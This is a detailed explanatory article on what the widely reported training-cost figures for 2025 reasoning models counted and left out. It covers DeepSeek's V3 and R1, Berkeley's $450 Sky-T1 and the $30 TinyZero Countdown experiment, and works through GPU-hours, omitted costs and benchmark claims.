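# The "$30", "$50" and "$450" reasoning models of 2025: what the cost figures counted and what they left out

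## What a training-cost figure counts, with DeepSeek's own numbers as the example

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 but did not publish its method. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that scored about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming tests. That January and February, several university groups announced that they had reproduced such abilities for $450, $30 or $50.

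Those prices were compared with DeepSeek's own cost figure of $5.576 million for V3, the model underneath R1. A figure for R1 itself, $294,000, followed in September 2025. All of these numbers come from the same short multiplication. DeepSeek's arithmetic is correct, and most of the confusion has been about which costs it covers.

### How a reasoning model gets made

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine which token it produces next. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions of the next token. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", in which a routing step picks a few blocks of parameters for each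 token, so only 37 billion are active at a time. The amount of computation, and therefore the cost, depends on the active parameters, not the total.

Pretraining produces a base model, and the cheap projects of 2025 all started from a model that someone else had paid to pretrain. Often its makers had also tuned it to follow instructions, as Alibaba had with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so it was a base model only in a loose sense.

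Developers then have two ways to make the base model reason. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they adjust its parameters until it imitates example answers to a set of questions. The steps written out in those answers are called reasoning traces. If a stronger model, called the teacher, wrote the answers, the procedure is called distillation. In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own steps to solve a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely.

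DeepSeek described its RL recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a preprint that it later expanded. It began with a model named R1-Zero, which it trained from V3's base by RL alone. At each step the system drew 32 questions and generated 16 answers to each. An answer earned reward for being correct and for keeping to a set format. The system then scored each answer against the other answers to the same question:

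score = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, ignoring the format reward. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update pushes the model toward the correct answers. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. This method therefore needs a base model that already gets some answers right.

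R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems worth 3.3 percentage points each, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. So DeepSeek went back to V3's base and used what it had learned from R1-Zero to train a second model, R1, with SFT on a few thousand cleaned-up examples, then a round of RL, then SFT on about 800,000 samples, and then a shorter round of RL. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for o1.

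DeepSeek also compared the two methods on one small base model, Qwen2.5-32B, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the Nature version of its paper. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of RL, and 72.6% after plain SFT on the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek had made with R1. SFT was cheaper and worked better, but it required R1 to have been trained first.

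### GPUs × hours × price

Training runs on graphics processors, or GPUs, and the unit of account is the GPU-hour: one processor in use for one hour. A training cost is then

cost = number of GPUs × hours × rental price per GPU-hour

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek assumed a price of $2 an hour for the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The full 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days. DeepSeek spent another 119,000 GPU-hours on extending the length of text V3 can take in, and 5,000 on SFT and RL.

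| Stage | GPUs × hours | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,048 × about 1,300 | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: longer context | not stated | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: SFT and RL | not stated | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 512 × 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | not stated | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 × 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
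| **R1 total** | | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The lower half of the table comes from the Nature supplement, and it checks out. Without DeepSeek's rounding, 512 × 198 is 101,376 and 512 × 80 is 40,960, so the total is 147,336 GPU-hours and $294,672. (DeepSeek also gave the length of the R1 run as "about 4 days", which would be 96 hours. Only 80 fits.)

Some reports, including HyperAI Super Neural's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover*, give 648 GPUs where the table gives 512. Running 648 GPUs for the same hours would cost about $370,000, so 648 can't be right. DeepSeek wrote the cluster size as "64*8", and the asterisk probably dropped out in copying. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* gives the training as 80 hours on 512 chips, but that covers only the last stage, which accounts for $82,000 of the $294,000.

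The price is the least certain term in the formula, because the $2 per GPU-hour is an assumption rather than a record of what DeepSeek paid. Nathan Lambert, who builds open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that outsiders do not know whether DeepSeek rents or owns its chips. Still, $2 looks reasonable as a going rate. The survey *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the RL stage of MiniMax-M1, another Chinese reasoning model, at $0.53 million for 512 H800s over three weeks. That is 258,048 GPU-hours at about $2.05 each.

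The dollar figure depends heavily on the assumed price of a GPU-hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to V3's size and data and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, roughly 10% fewer than DeepSeek reported. It estimates the cost at $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, because it assumes cheaper computation. So GPU-hours are the better figure to compare, and a dollar figure is hard to use without a stated hourly price.

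### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek wrote that the costs in its V3 figure "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and exclude earlier research and ablation experiments, which are trial runs that change or remove one component to find out whether it matters. Outside observers soon objected that the figure also leaves out salaries, data acquisition and annotation, and failed runs, according to *How DeepSeek Did It*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

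The $10,000 line for V3's SFT and RL also has a less obvious omission. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the reasoning examples for that stage came from an internal R1 model and from specialist models that DeepSeek had trained for mathematics, code and other domains. The V3 table has no line for any of these models. The stage was cheap partly because the expensive work had gone into them beforehand. (R1 also depended on V3, which DeepSeek later used to tidy up R1-Zero's traces for R1's training.) Some of the university groups' prices likewise covered a small last stage that relied on a teacher model whose cost wasn't counted.

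The largest cost missing from R1's $294,000 is that of training V3, its base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of a Nature news report, correctly notes that the sum "comes on top of the $6 million or so" for the base model. Adding V3's $5.576 million brings the total to $5.87 million, of which R1 accounts for 5%.

DeepSeek's supplement also describes a good deal of work for which the cost table has no line:

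- preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, on older A100 chips;
- RL on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which "consistently failed to yield meaningful improvements" on AIME problems;
- two methods that DeepSeek tried and gave up, one that graded each reasoning step separately and one that borrowed the tree search of the Go program AlphaGo;
- human annotators, who rewrote traces in a conversational style and checked the machine-made rewrites;
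- six small Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and the RL run on Qwen2.5-32B that it set beside them.

DeepSeek gave no prices for any of this, but a rough guess is possible for the Qwen2.5-32B comparison experiment. It used 512 answers per step, the same as R1-Zero, and ran for about as many steps on a model with nearly as many active parameters (32 billion against 37 billion). If the answers were of similar length, the run would have cost on the order of R1-Zero's $202,000, and including it could have raised the published total by roughly two thirds.

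Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples that OpenAI's models had generated, but conceded that some web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI models. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told Nature's reporter that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggest the recipe works without such help. That seems the best reading of the evidence. R1 learned mostly from R1-Zero, which DeepSeek paid to train and included in its cost figure.

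### Epoch AI's check

The low cost of DeepSeek's models helped send technology shares down in January 2025, according to CTV News, and many people did not believe the cost was that low. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI computing, examined the numbers within weeks of R1's release and found the V3 figure plausible and, if anything, high.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For V3 that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or a little over 3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H800 can do at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 2,048 of them could have done about 1.5 × 10²⁵ in the 55 days of the run. DeepSeek therefore needed only around 23% of its chips' theoretical capacity, an unremarkable rate that a developer could reach without any secret trick.

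Epoch thought the real puzzle was why the run had cost so much, and its answer was traffic between chips. V3's experts are on different GPUs, and the model sends each token to eight of them in nearly every layer. Sending the tokens to their experts in the forward pass, without counting the return trips, means moving about 10²⁰ bytes, which would keep the cluster's slower links busy for more than 11 days. With the return trips and the backward pass included, communication could easily have taken longer than the whole run. DeepSeek avoided this by having the chips compute while data was in transit and by arranging the experts so that most of the traffic stayed on faster links.

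Sceptics fairly pointed out that V3 beats Llama 3 70B, which took about twice the computation to train. Epoch attributed the difference to better algorithms, since the Llama model lacks several of V3's design features. Other models' training hours support the claim that V3 is not an outlier. *Buy versus Build an LLM* gives 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss and about 6 million H200-hours for the Swiss model Apertus-70B, which has nearly twice V3's active parameters and a similar amount of training text. Llama 3 405B, the model in the comparison that embarrassed Meta, took 30.8 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many as V3, but it also has eleven times as many active parameters (405 billion against 37 billion).

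Anyone can confirm V3's size from the released files, but the figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens comes only from DeepSeek. Epoch and *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* both rely on figures that DeepSeek reported. Their checks show that the training hours follow from the model's design, but they can't rule out that DeepSeek did other training while developing it.

No figure for R1 had been published yet, so Epoch estimated one. It multiplied 8,000 training steps by 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question, 4,000 tokens per answer, 37 billion active parameters and 8 operations per parameter per token. The product was 6.1 × 10²³ operations, or about $1 million at V3's efficiency. The step count and answer length came from charts in DeepSeek's preprint, and the 1,024 and 64 came from an earlier DeepSeek paper. Epoch was least sure of the number of questions. A second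 round of RL might double the cost and a smaller batch might halve it, so Epoch settled on about $1 million for everything between V3 and R1, and thought this was as likely to be too high as too low.

The true total was $294,000, less than a third of that. Epoch's assumed batch size was off by far more. R1-Zero produced 512 answers per step, not 65,536, so it generated about 5 million answers over the whole run instead of 500 million. This hundredfold error in the number of answers led to only a fivefold error in the cost of R1-Zero, so each answer cost about twenty times more than Epoch's method implied. Longer answers probably account for some of this, since DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 tokens and later 65,536. Idle chips probably account for much of the rest, because a batch isn't finished until its longest answer is. Epoch's estimate was decent partly because it overestimated the number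 of answers but underestimated the cost of each. The errors also show that the cost of RL is much harder to work out from first principles than that of pretraining.

### The objection from SemiAnalysis

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), writing for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis in *DeepSeek Debates*, called the "$6M" headline figure for V3 wrong. They compared it to presenting one item from a product's bill of materials as the whole cost. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. They put its total investment in servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million for operating them, and estimated that it had around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the generation that includes the H800. They also pointed to the several months a team spent developing multi-head latent attention, a V3 feature that cuts the memory the model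 needs when it generates text.

These are an outside firm's estimates, and none of the large sums is for V3 alone. DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and Patel and colleagues noted that the two use them for trading, serving users and research as well as training. Because the preprint didn't report computation, they also suspected that R1 had needed more chips than DeepSeek wanted to admit, especially for generating data. That side argument now looks weak, because the table DeepSeek eventually published lists only 512 chips and $10,000 for data.

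The main objection still stands, and it doesn't conflict with Epoch's finding. Epoch asked whether a run of this design would take about 2.8 million GPU-hours. SemiAnalysis asked what a company has to own and spend before it can design such a run and expect it to work. Both answers can be right because renting a cluster for one run costs much less than buying it. At $30,000 per chip, the market price that Lambert uses for an H100, V3's cluster of 2,048 would cost about $61 million to buy. The $5.576 million is the rent for the less than two months that DeepSeek needed it for V3. The objection wasn't to DeepSeek's own report, which had excluded research from the figure, but to people who repeated the number without mentioning that exclusion. Lambert, who had first written that the cited numbers "are not yet true", added a note to his Interconnects essay to make that clear.

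### Final-run cost, development cost, marginal cost

"Training cost" can therefore mean at least three things. One is the final-run cost, the price of the single run that produced the released model. For V3, this is close to the published $5.576 million. For R1, it is strictly the $82,000 spent on training R1 itself. DeepSeek's total for R1 also includes the cost of R1-Zero and the fine-tuning data.

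The development cost is everything the developer spent to reach the released model, including data, trial runs, failed runs, evaluation and staff. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows this figure for V3. Lambert guessed that pretraining experiments took 2 to 4 times the computation of the reported run, which would add $11 million to $21 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That excludes salaries, and V3's report lists 139 technical authors. He suggested that running the whole company for a year cost closer to $500 million, but that would cover more than one model.

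The marginal cost is what the next person must pay to repeat the result, given what is already free to use, and it depends heavily on what "repeat" means. Anyone can download V3 as a starting point without paying for its training, but making it again from raw text would cost more than $5.576 million, because DeepSeek released neither its training data nor its full training code. Lambert said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*) that without the data the cost of replication would be "far, far higher" than the GPU rental. He had written earlier that the published cost would be true at face value if the full data and code were available.

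Marginal cost also falls over time without anyone becoming more efficient. Before R1's release on January 20, 2025, a small group could not get its traces. Afterward, the group could download the model and generate them for the cost of running it, and its accounts did not include the $294,000 and $5.576 million in training costs behind the model.

### The bill

The cost of a reasoning model has seven parts, whether a company or a few students built it. DeepSeek disclosed more than most developers, but four of the seven have no published figure for R1.

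| Item | What it covers | In the case of R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Pretraining of the model that the run starts from | V3, about $5.6 million; outside the $294,000 |
| Teacher traces | Buying, generating or downloading the reasoning traces | R1-Zero, in effect R1's first teacher, $202,000; creation of the fine-tuning data, $10,000 |
| Data selection | Collecting, filtering and checking problems and traces | Annotators and filtering; no separate figure |
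| Final run | The run that produced the released model | $82,000 |
| Other runs | Trials, failed runs, tuning of settings | Trials on a 30-billion-parameter model, failed runs on smaller ones, two abandoned methods; no figure |
| Evaluation | Running the tests, during training and after it | 64 answers to every AIME problem for a single score; no figure |
| Staff | Salaries and annotators' pay | No figure |

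## Sky-T1 and the $450 figure

On January 10, 2025, ten days before R1 came out, the NovaSky team at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1-32B-Preview, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The announcement, *Sky-T1*, used the slogan "Train your own O1 preview model within $450". O1-preview was the early version of o1, and the full version followed in December 2024.

The team said it calculated its figure from 19 hours of training on 8 Nvidia H100 chips, at the price charged by Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. The run used 8 × 19 = 152 GPU-hours, so $450 works out to about $2.96 per GPU-hour. At an even $3, the total would be $456, slightly more than the stated "within $450". At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, the same run would have cost $304. DeepSeek's total for R1 was 147,000 GPU-hours, nearly a thousand times as many.

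### The recipe

Sky-T1 is a product of distillation. Its teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that Alibaba had made free to download, with 32.5 billion parameters according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ model takes on OpenAI o1 with enhanced reasoning capabilities*. The team had little choice of teacher. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Reinforcement Learning in Improving Reasoning Models*, a later post from the same group, explained that before R1 no other downloadable model wrote long reasoning traces. The work then went as follows:

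1. The team collected hard problems from public sets: competition mathematics from NuminaMath, and programming tasks from APPS and TACO. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, rated their difficulty.
2. QwQ wrote out a reasoning trace and an answer for each problem.
3. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the traces into a fixed layout.
4. The team discarded wrong answers. For mathematics it compared the answer with the known solution, and for programming it ran the code against tests.
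5. It added about 1,000 science problems and puzzles from STILL-2, an earlier open project, and ended up with 17,000 examples.
6. It ran SFT on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with three passes over the examples in batches of 96. That comes to about 530 updates of the model's parameters.

The $450 covers only step 6. It excludes the data work and what Alibaba spent on pretraining the base model and training QwQ.

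(The numbers in step 5 are loose. The announcement lists 10,000 mathematics, 5,000 coding and 1,000 other examples, which makes 16,000. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, the team's paper on Sky-T1, give 12,000 mathematics and 5,000 coding examples.)

For the coding problems, at least, the team seems to have rewritten the traces before checking them. Its software treated the last block of code as the finished program, and only about 25% of QwQ's APPS answers passed that way. After GPT-4o-mini reformatted the answers, more than 90% passed. So the team probably paid to rewrite some traces that it then discarded.

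### What the traces may have cost

The team gave no cost for the first five steps, but two weeks later it gave one for similar work. *Think Less, Achieve More* (Griggs, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up model, for which the team had Sky-T1 answer 12,000 mathematics questions eight times each. Generating the 96,000 answers took about 8 hours on 8 H100s and cost about $190, or $2 per thousand answers. QwQ is the same size as Sky-T1 and its answers are similarly long-winded, so they should cost about the same to generate.

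The next unknown is how many answers QwQ had to write for the team to keep 16,000. *Bespoke-Stratos* describes Bespoke Labs' rerun of the pipeline with R1 as the teacher. Sky-T1's method of checking mathematics answers kept 25% of R1's solutions. A better check kept 73%, because the original had often failed to find the answer in a correct solution. If QwQ's rate was between those two, it wrote 22,000 to 64,000 answers, at a cost of $44 to $127. But Sky-T1's problems were harder than the follow-up's, and harder problems draw longer answers. A model that Li and colleagues trained on QwQ's traces averaged 3,972 tokens on a standard mathematics test and 8,616 on olympiad problems. Doubling the $127 to allow for longer answers gives about $250.

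Market prices give a similar estimate. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* lists companies that served QwQ for $0.20 to $1.20 per million output tokens. At 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, generating the answers would have cost $18 to $614.

OpenAI also charged for the rewriting, at GPT-4o-mini's rates of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Rewriting 16,000 traces of 5,000 tokens each would have cost $60, or perhaps four times as much if the team also rewrote everything it later discarded. The data probably cost between $100 and $500 in total, so including it might have raised the $450 figure to between $550 and $950. Bespoke paid about $800 for its traces from R1, a much larger teacher model, which is more than Sky-T1's training run cost.

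The slogan "Train your own" is still true as a claim about marginal cost. The team put all 17,000 examples online, so anyone who wanted to repeat the run in January 2025 could download the base model and the data for free, rent 8 GPUs for 19 hours and pay Lambda about $450. The figure becomes misleading when readers take it for the cost of developing Sky-T1, or of creating the reasoning ability in the first place.

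The team's own experiments also suggest that it could have spent less on the data. Li and colleagues trained the same base model on about 4,600 traces that all ended in wrong answers. It averaged 63.1% over four mathematics tests, against 66.3% with correct traces and 56.7% before any training. When they replaced 70% of the digits in the traces with random ones, the model still averaged 62.0%. But when they shuffled the reasoning steps into random order, the average fell to 56.1%, slightly below the score before training. The model mostly learned from QwQ to try something, check it and go back, and it could learn this from few examples, even incorrect ones.

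### The runs before the last one

The $450 also doesn't cover several other runs mentioned in the announcement. The team first tried models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and saw "only modest improvements". For instance, a 14-billion-parameter coding model's score on the programming test LiveCodeBench rose from 42.6% to 46.3%. The smaller models often produced repetitive text.

The team then trained the 32-billion-parameter model on 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 16.7% to 43.3%. Adding coding examples from APPS lowered the score to 36.7%, which the team attributed to the different styles of reasoning that mathematics and code require. The team therefore added harder mathematics and coding problems, and the model trained on the final mixture scored 43.3% again.

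That makes at least four training runs before the $450 run. If cost rises in proportion to the number of examples and parameters, and each coding set had about 5,000 examples, the mathematics-only run cost about $95, the run with added code about $225, and the two small models less than $100 together. The total is around $400, nearly as much as the final run. This is a minimum, since it counts only one run at each of the smaller sizes and no unreported failures. However, the team needed less trial and error than most because it took its training settings largely from STILL-2, and somebody else had already paid for that tuning.

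The AIME scores are also less certain than the team presents them. On a 30-problem test, 43.3% is 13 problems and 36.7% is 11. The standard error of such a score is √(0.43 × 0.57 ÷ 30), or about 9 percentage points, so a drop of two problems may be chance. The first jump, from 5 problems to 13, looks solid. It came from the run that cost about $95, and the rest of the $450 mostly bought better programming performance.

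Li and colleagues trained at least 30 more models for their paper, 18 of them on sets of about 4,600 traces to find out which features of a trace matter. At Sky-T1's rate, each of those 18 would cost about $120, or about $2,200 in total. It would be unfair to include this in Sky-T1's cost, because the model already existed, but it suggests what a small group spends to understand a $450 run.

It is also unclear whether anyone paid the $450. The team thanked Lambda and Anyscale, a software company with roots at Berkeley, for computing support, and later also thanked the data company Databricks. The figure is a list price for computing time that the team may have received for free.

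### "On par with o1-preview"

The team claimed that Sky-T1 "performs on par with o1-preview on popular reasoning and coding benchmarks". These are the scores it published, in percent:

| Test | Base model | Sky-T1 | QwQ (teacher) | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 76.2 | 82.4 | 85.4 | 81.4 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 84.6 | 86.3 | 90.7 | 92.9 |
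| LiveCodeBench, medium | 40.8 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 54.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 9.8 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 16.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 45.5 | 56.8 | 52.5 | 75.2 |

On these numbers, the claim is fair for mathematics and programming but wrong for science. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written to be hard even for people with a doctorate in another field. Sky-T1 scores 18.4 points below o1-preview on this test, a difference of about 36 questions, which is far too large to be due to chance. The gap is consistent with Sky-T1's training. SFT on 17,000 traces taught the model to work through a problem at length, but the traces contained little science, and o1-preview probably also knew more science.

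Even in mathematics, the match is less impressive than it looks. The team soon revised its MATH500 scores, and a mid-January copy of the project's front page, in Ecosyste.ms' *Sky-T1* (2025), lists 86.4% for Sky-T1 and 81.4% for the base model, the same score as o1-preview. If the base model matches o1-preview before any reasoning training, a match on MATH500 is no evidence that the training reproduced anything.

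On AIME 2024, Sky-T1 beat o1-preview by one problem, 13 to 12. When Li and colleagues ran SFT on 17,000 QwQ traces for their paper a month later, they reported 33.3% for the resulting model, 33.3% for QwQ and 44.6% for o1-preview, which put the trained model 11 points behind o1-preview. They didn't explain the change, but with only 30 problems, small differences in the test procedure can easily move a score this far. The team responded sensibly with its February models by averaging over eight answers to each AIME problem.

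The comparison was with o1-preview. The full o1 solved almost twice as many AIME problems as Sky-T1. Some coverage left out this distinction. For example, Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Announces Sky-T1-32B Open Source AI Model* (2025) said Sky-T1 outshone "OpenAI's o1".

### The student and its teacher

The comparison with QwQ is more revealing. QwQ did better than Sky-T1 on both mathematics tests and on easy programming problems, and about equally well on the harder ones. Sky-T1's only clear lead in the table is on GPQA, the science test, where it scored 56.8% to QwQ's 52.5%, and that lead is doubtful. LLM Stats lists GPQA scores of 65.2% for QwQ and 73.3% for o1-preview. The team's score for o1-preview is close to the listed one, but its score for QwQ is almost 13 points lower, so its test setup probably put QwQ at a disadvantage.

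So a free reasoning model of the same size, and probably a slightly better one, was available before the team spent any money. The run transferred most of one Alibaba model's reasoning ability to another, rather than making an expensive ability cheap.

The transfer did have a practical benefit, since Sky-T1 was better than QwQ for many everyday uses. QwQ was bad at following instructions and scored 42.5% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows requests about the form of its answer. Sky-T1 scored 75.8%, almost as high as its base model (78.7%), according to NovaSky's *SkyThought* (2025), a later version of the project's front page. On a test of calling outside software tools, Sky-T1 scored 53.2% and QwQ 17.4%.

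On January 22, two days after R1's release, Bespoke Labs published its version of Sky-T1, which used the same base model and about as many examples, but with reasoning traces from R1 instead of QwQ. It scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, six problems more than Sky-T1. Bespoke had also improved the answer check, but correct answers mattered little in Li and colleagues' experiments, so most of the gain probably came from using R1 as the teacher.

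The team deserves credit for publishing enough detail to make this kind of accounting possible. It released the model, the 17,000 examples, the code for producing them, the training log and the evaluation code, and it stated the number of chips, the hours and the price list behind its figure. It also reported the small models' disappointing results and the data mixture that seemed to make performance worse. Alibaba had published QwQ's parameters but neither its data nor its training code, and OpenAI had published none of these for o1.

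### How the team priced its later models

On January 23, Griggs and colleagues released a follow-up, Sky-T1-32B-Flash, with a more complete account of its cost. Sky-T1 tended to overthink, and wrote more than 1,000 tokens in reply to "What is 1+1?", so the team trained it to prefer short correct answers over long ones. This cut the length of its answers by more than 30% at about the same accuracy. What the team called the complete recipe cost $275: $190 for generating answers, $25 for rewriting them and $60 for the training run. The $450 figure for Sky-T1 counted only the training run, so the comparable figure for Flash is $60.

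The $275 did not include the search for good settings. Griggs and colleagues wrote that the results were sensitive to three settings, and that they had explored part of a grid of 18 combinations. If each trial was a full run, it would have added about $60, and four trials would have cost nearly as much as the published total.

In February the team turned to RL and smaller models. Training Sky-T1-mini cost about $870, for 36 hours on 8 H100s. It started from a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, and the RL added 4 points on AIME 2024. The team built Sky-T1-7B from a Qwen mathematics model in four alternating stages of SFT and RL. Cao and colleagues gave no price for it, but reported that the first RL stage ran for about 44 hours on 8 H100s. At $3 per GPU-hour, that stage alone would have cost about $1,050, more than twice the $450 figure for Sky-T1, which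 has over four times as many parameters.

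## TinyZero and the $30 figure

TinyZero, the cheapest of the headline projects, had no teacher model, unlike Sky-T1, which was trained on a teacher's reasoning traces. Jiayi Pan, a PhD student at Berkeley, and five colleagues applied R1-Zero's method, RL from a base model with no examples to imitate, to a model that fits on two GPUs. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, Pan opened the code repository on January 21, 2025, the day after R1's release. He announced the result on X three days later. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *TinyZero*, the repository's front page, "You can experience the Ahah moment yourself for < $30". DeepSeek had used "aha moment" for the stage of training when R1-Zero began to reconsider its first approach to a problem.

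The base model was Qwen2.5-3B, with 3 billion parameters, and the task was a number puzzle from the television game show Countdown. Pan's announcement began, "We reproduced DeepSeek R1-Zero in the CountDown game, and it just works". Many readers remembered only the price, partly because of headlines such as The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*.

### One puzzle, from prompt to reward

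In TinyZero's version of Countdown, the model gets three or four numbers and must combine all of them by basic arithmetic to hit a target exactly. A user's guide on the developer site of ByteDance's cloud business, Volcengine's *动手复现 DeepSeek-R1-Zero 顿悟时刻* (roughly, "Reproducing DeepSeek-R1-Zero's aha moment yourself"), reprints the code and a logged example:

1. **Prompt.** "Using the numbers [84, 54, 66], create an equation that equals 96." The prompt also asks for the working inside one pair of tags and the final equation inside another, and it supplies the first words of the reply: "Let me solve this step by step."
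2. **Attempt.** The model restates the task in one sentence and answers 84 − 54 + 66.
3. **Check.** A short program pulls the equation out of the answer tags, confirms that 84, 54 and 66 each appear exactly once, and works out the result, 96.
4. **Reward.** The attempt earns 1. An equation with the wrong result, such as 84 + 54 − 66 = 72, would have earned 0.1, and a reply with no equation in the answer tags would have earned 0.

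The 0.1 rewards the model for using the right format before it can solve many puzzles. The check looks for the answer only on the last line of the reply, so a correct equation followed by another line scores zero. It also doesn't score the working, so the logged attempt got full marks without showing any.

The training set has 327,680 of these puzzles, and nobody had to write out solutions for them, which makes Countdown an unusually cheap task for RL.

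### How the reward leads to search

The reward code does not explicitly reward searching or self-checking. These behaviors spread because they make the last equation more likely to be right. A single guess usually fails because three numbers can make 192 expressions (6 orders × 16 choices of operations × 2 ways to place the brackets) and four numbers can make 7,680, though many are equivalent.

Suppose a guess is right 10% of the time, and the model sometimes makes up to five different guesses in one attempt, checking each and stopping when one works. If the guesses are independent, an attempt with up to five succeeds 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% of the time. Suppose the model then makes 16 attempts at a puzzle, 12 with a single guess and 4 with up to five. On average the 12 produce 1.2 correct answers and the 4 produce 1.6, so a quarter of the attempts yields more than half of the successes. The update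 makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including remarks like "that's still not 45, let me try something else", so in the next round the model tries several guesses more often.

Philipp Schmid's tutorial *Mini-R1* (2025), an independent repeat of the experiment, shows this happening in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B. The model had the format right after about 50 steps, and solved about 25% of puzzles at step 100, 40% at step 200 and 50% at step 450. In one early trace, it had to make 45 from 59, 80 and 66. It got 73, then wrote that 125 − 80 would give 45 but rejected this. It got 73 three more times by rearranging the same sum, and finally returned to (59 + 66) − 80.

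After step 200, the model mostly listed trial calculations instead of writing prose. Asked to make 78 from 39, 16 and 55, it rejected 55 + 39 − 16 because it had added 55 and 39 to get 84. It then accepted 55 − 16 + 39, which is the same calculation in a different order. The model did check its own work, but not reliably, and the reward program scored only the final equation.

RL works only if the base model already gets some answers right, and Pan's comparison of model sizes fits that. He reported in his thread that the model with 0.5 billion parameters guessed an answer and stopped, while those with 1.5 billion or more learned to search and to check and revise their answers. (Starlog's *TinyZero* lists the 1.5-billion model among the failures, which contradicts the thread.) Later experiments comparing Qwen and Llama models on Countdown showed that the base model's size isn't the only thing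 about it that matters.

A model with half a billion parameters is large enough for Countdown if it is first trained on example solutions. In a Stanford course project, Faierman, Jia and Hsu began with SFT on such solutions, and their model averaged a score of 0.46 before any RL.

### Rebuilding the $30

Pan and colleagues stated that the 3-billion-parameter model needs two GPUs. The repository's front page doesn't include the GPU type, the length of the run or the hourly price, so readers can't recalculate the $30 figure exactly from it. Pan and colleagues also linked a public log of the experiments. Such logs record how long each run took, but they don't show what the GPUs cost to rent.

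Secondhand accounts fill the gap. The Volcengine guide says the original experiment ran on two H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Human Progress, a website on technological and economic progress, reported two H200s for under five hours "at just $6.40 per hour". The article isn't a careful source, since it credits TinyZero with "DeepSeek-level performance", but its numbers are consistent if $6.40 was the hourly price for both chips, because $30 would then buy 4 hours and 41 minutes. At $6.40 per chip, five hours would cost $64, more than twice the headline figure.

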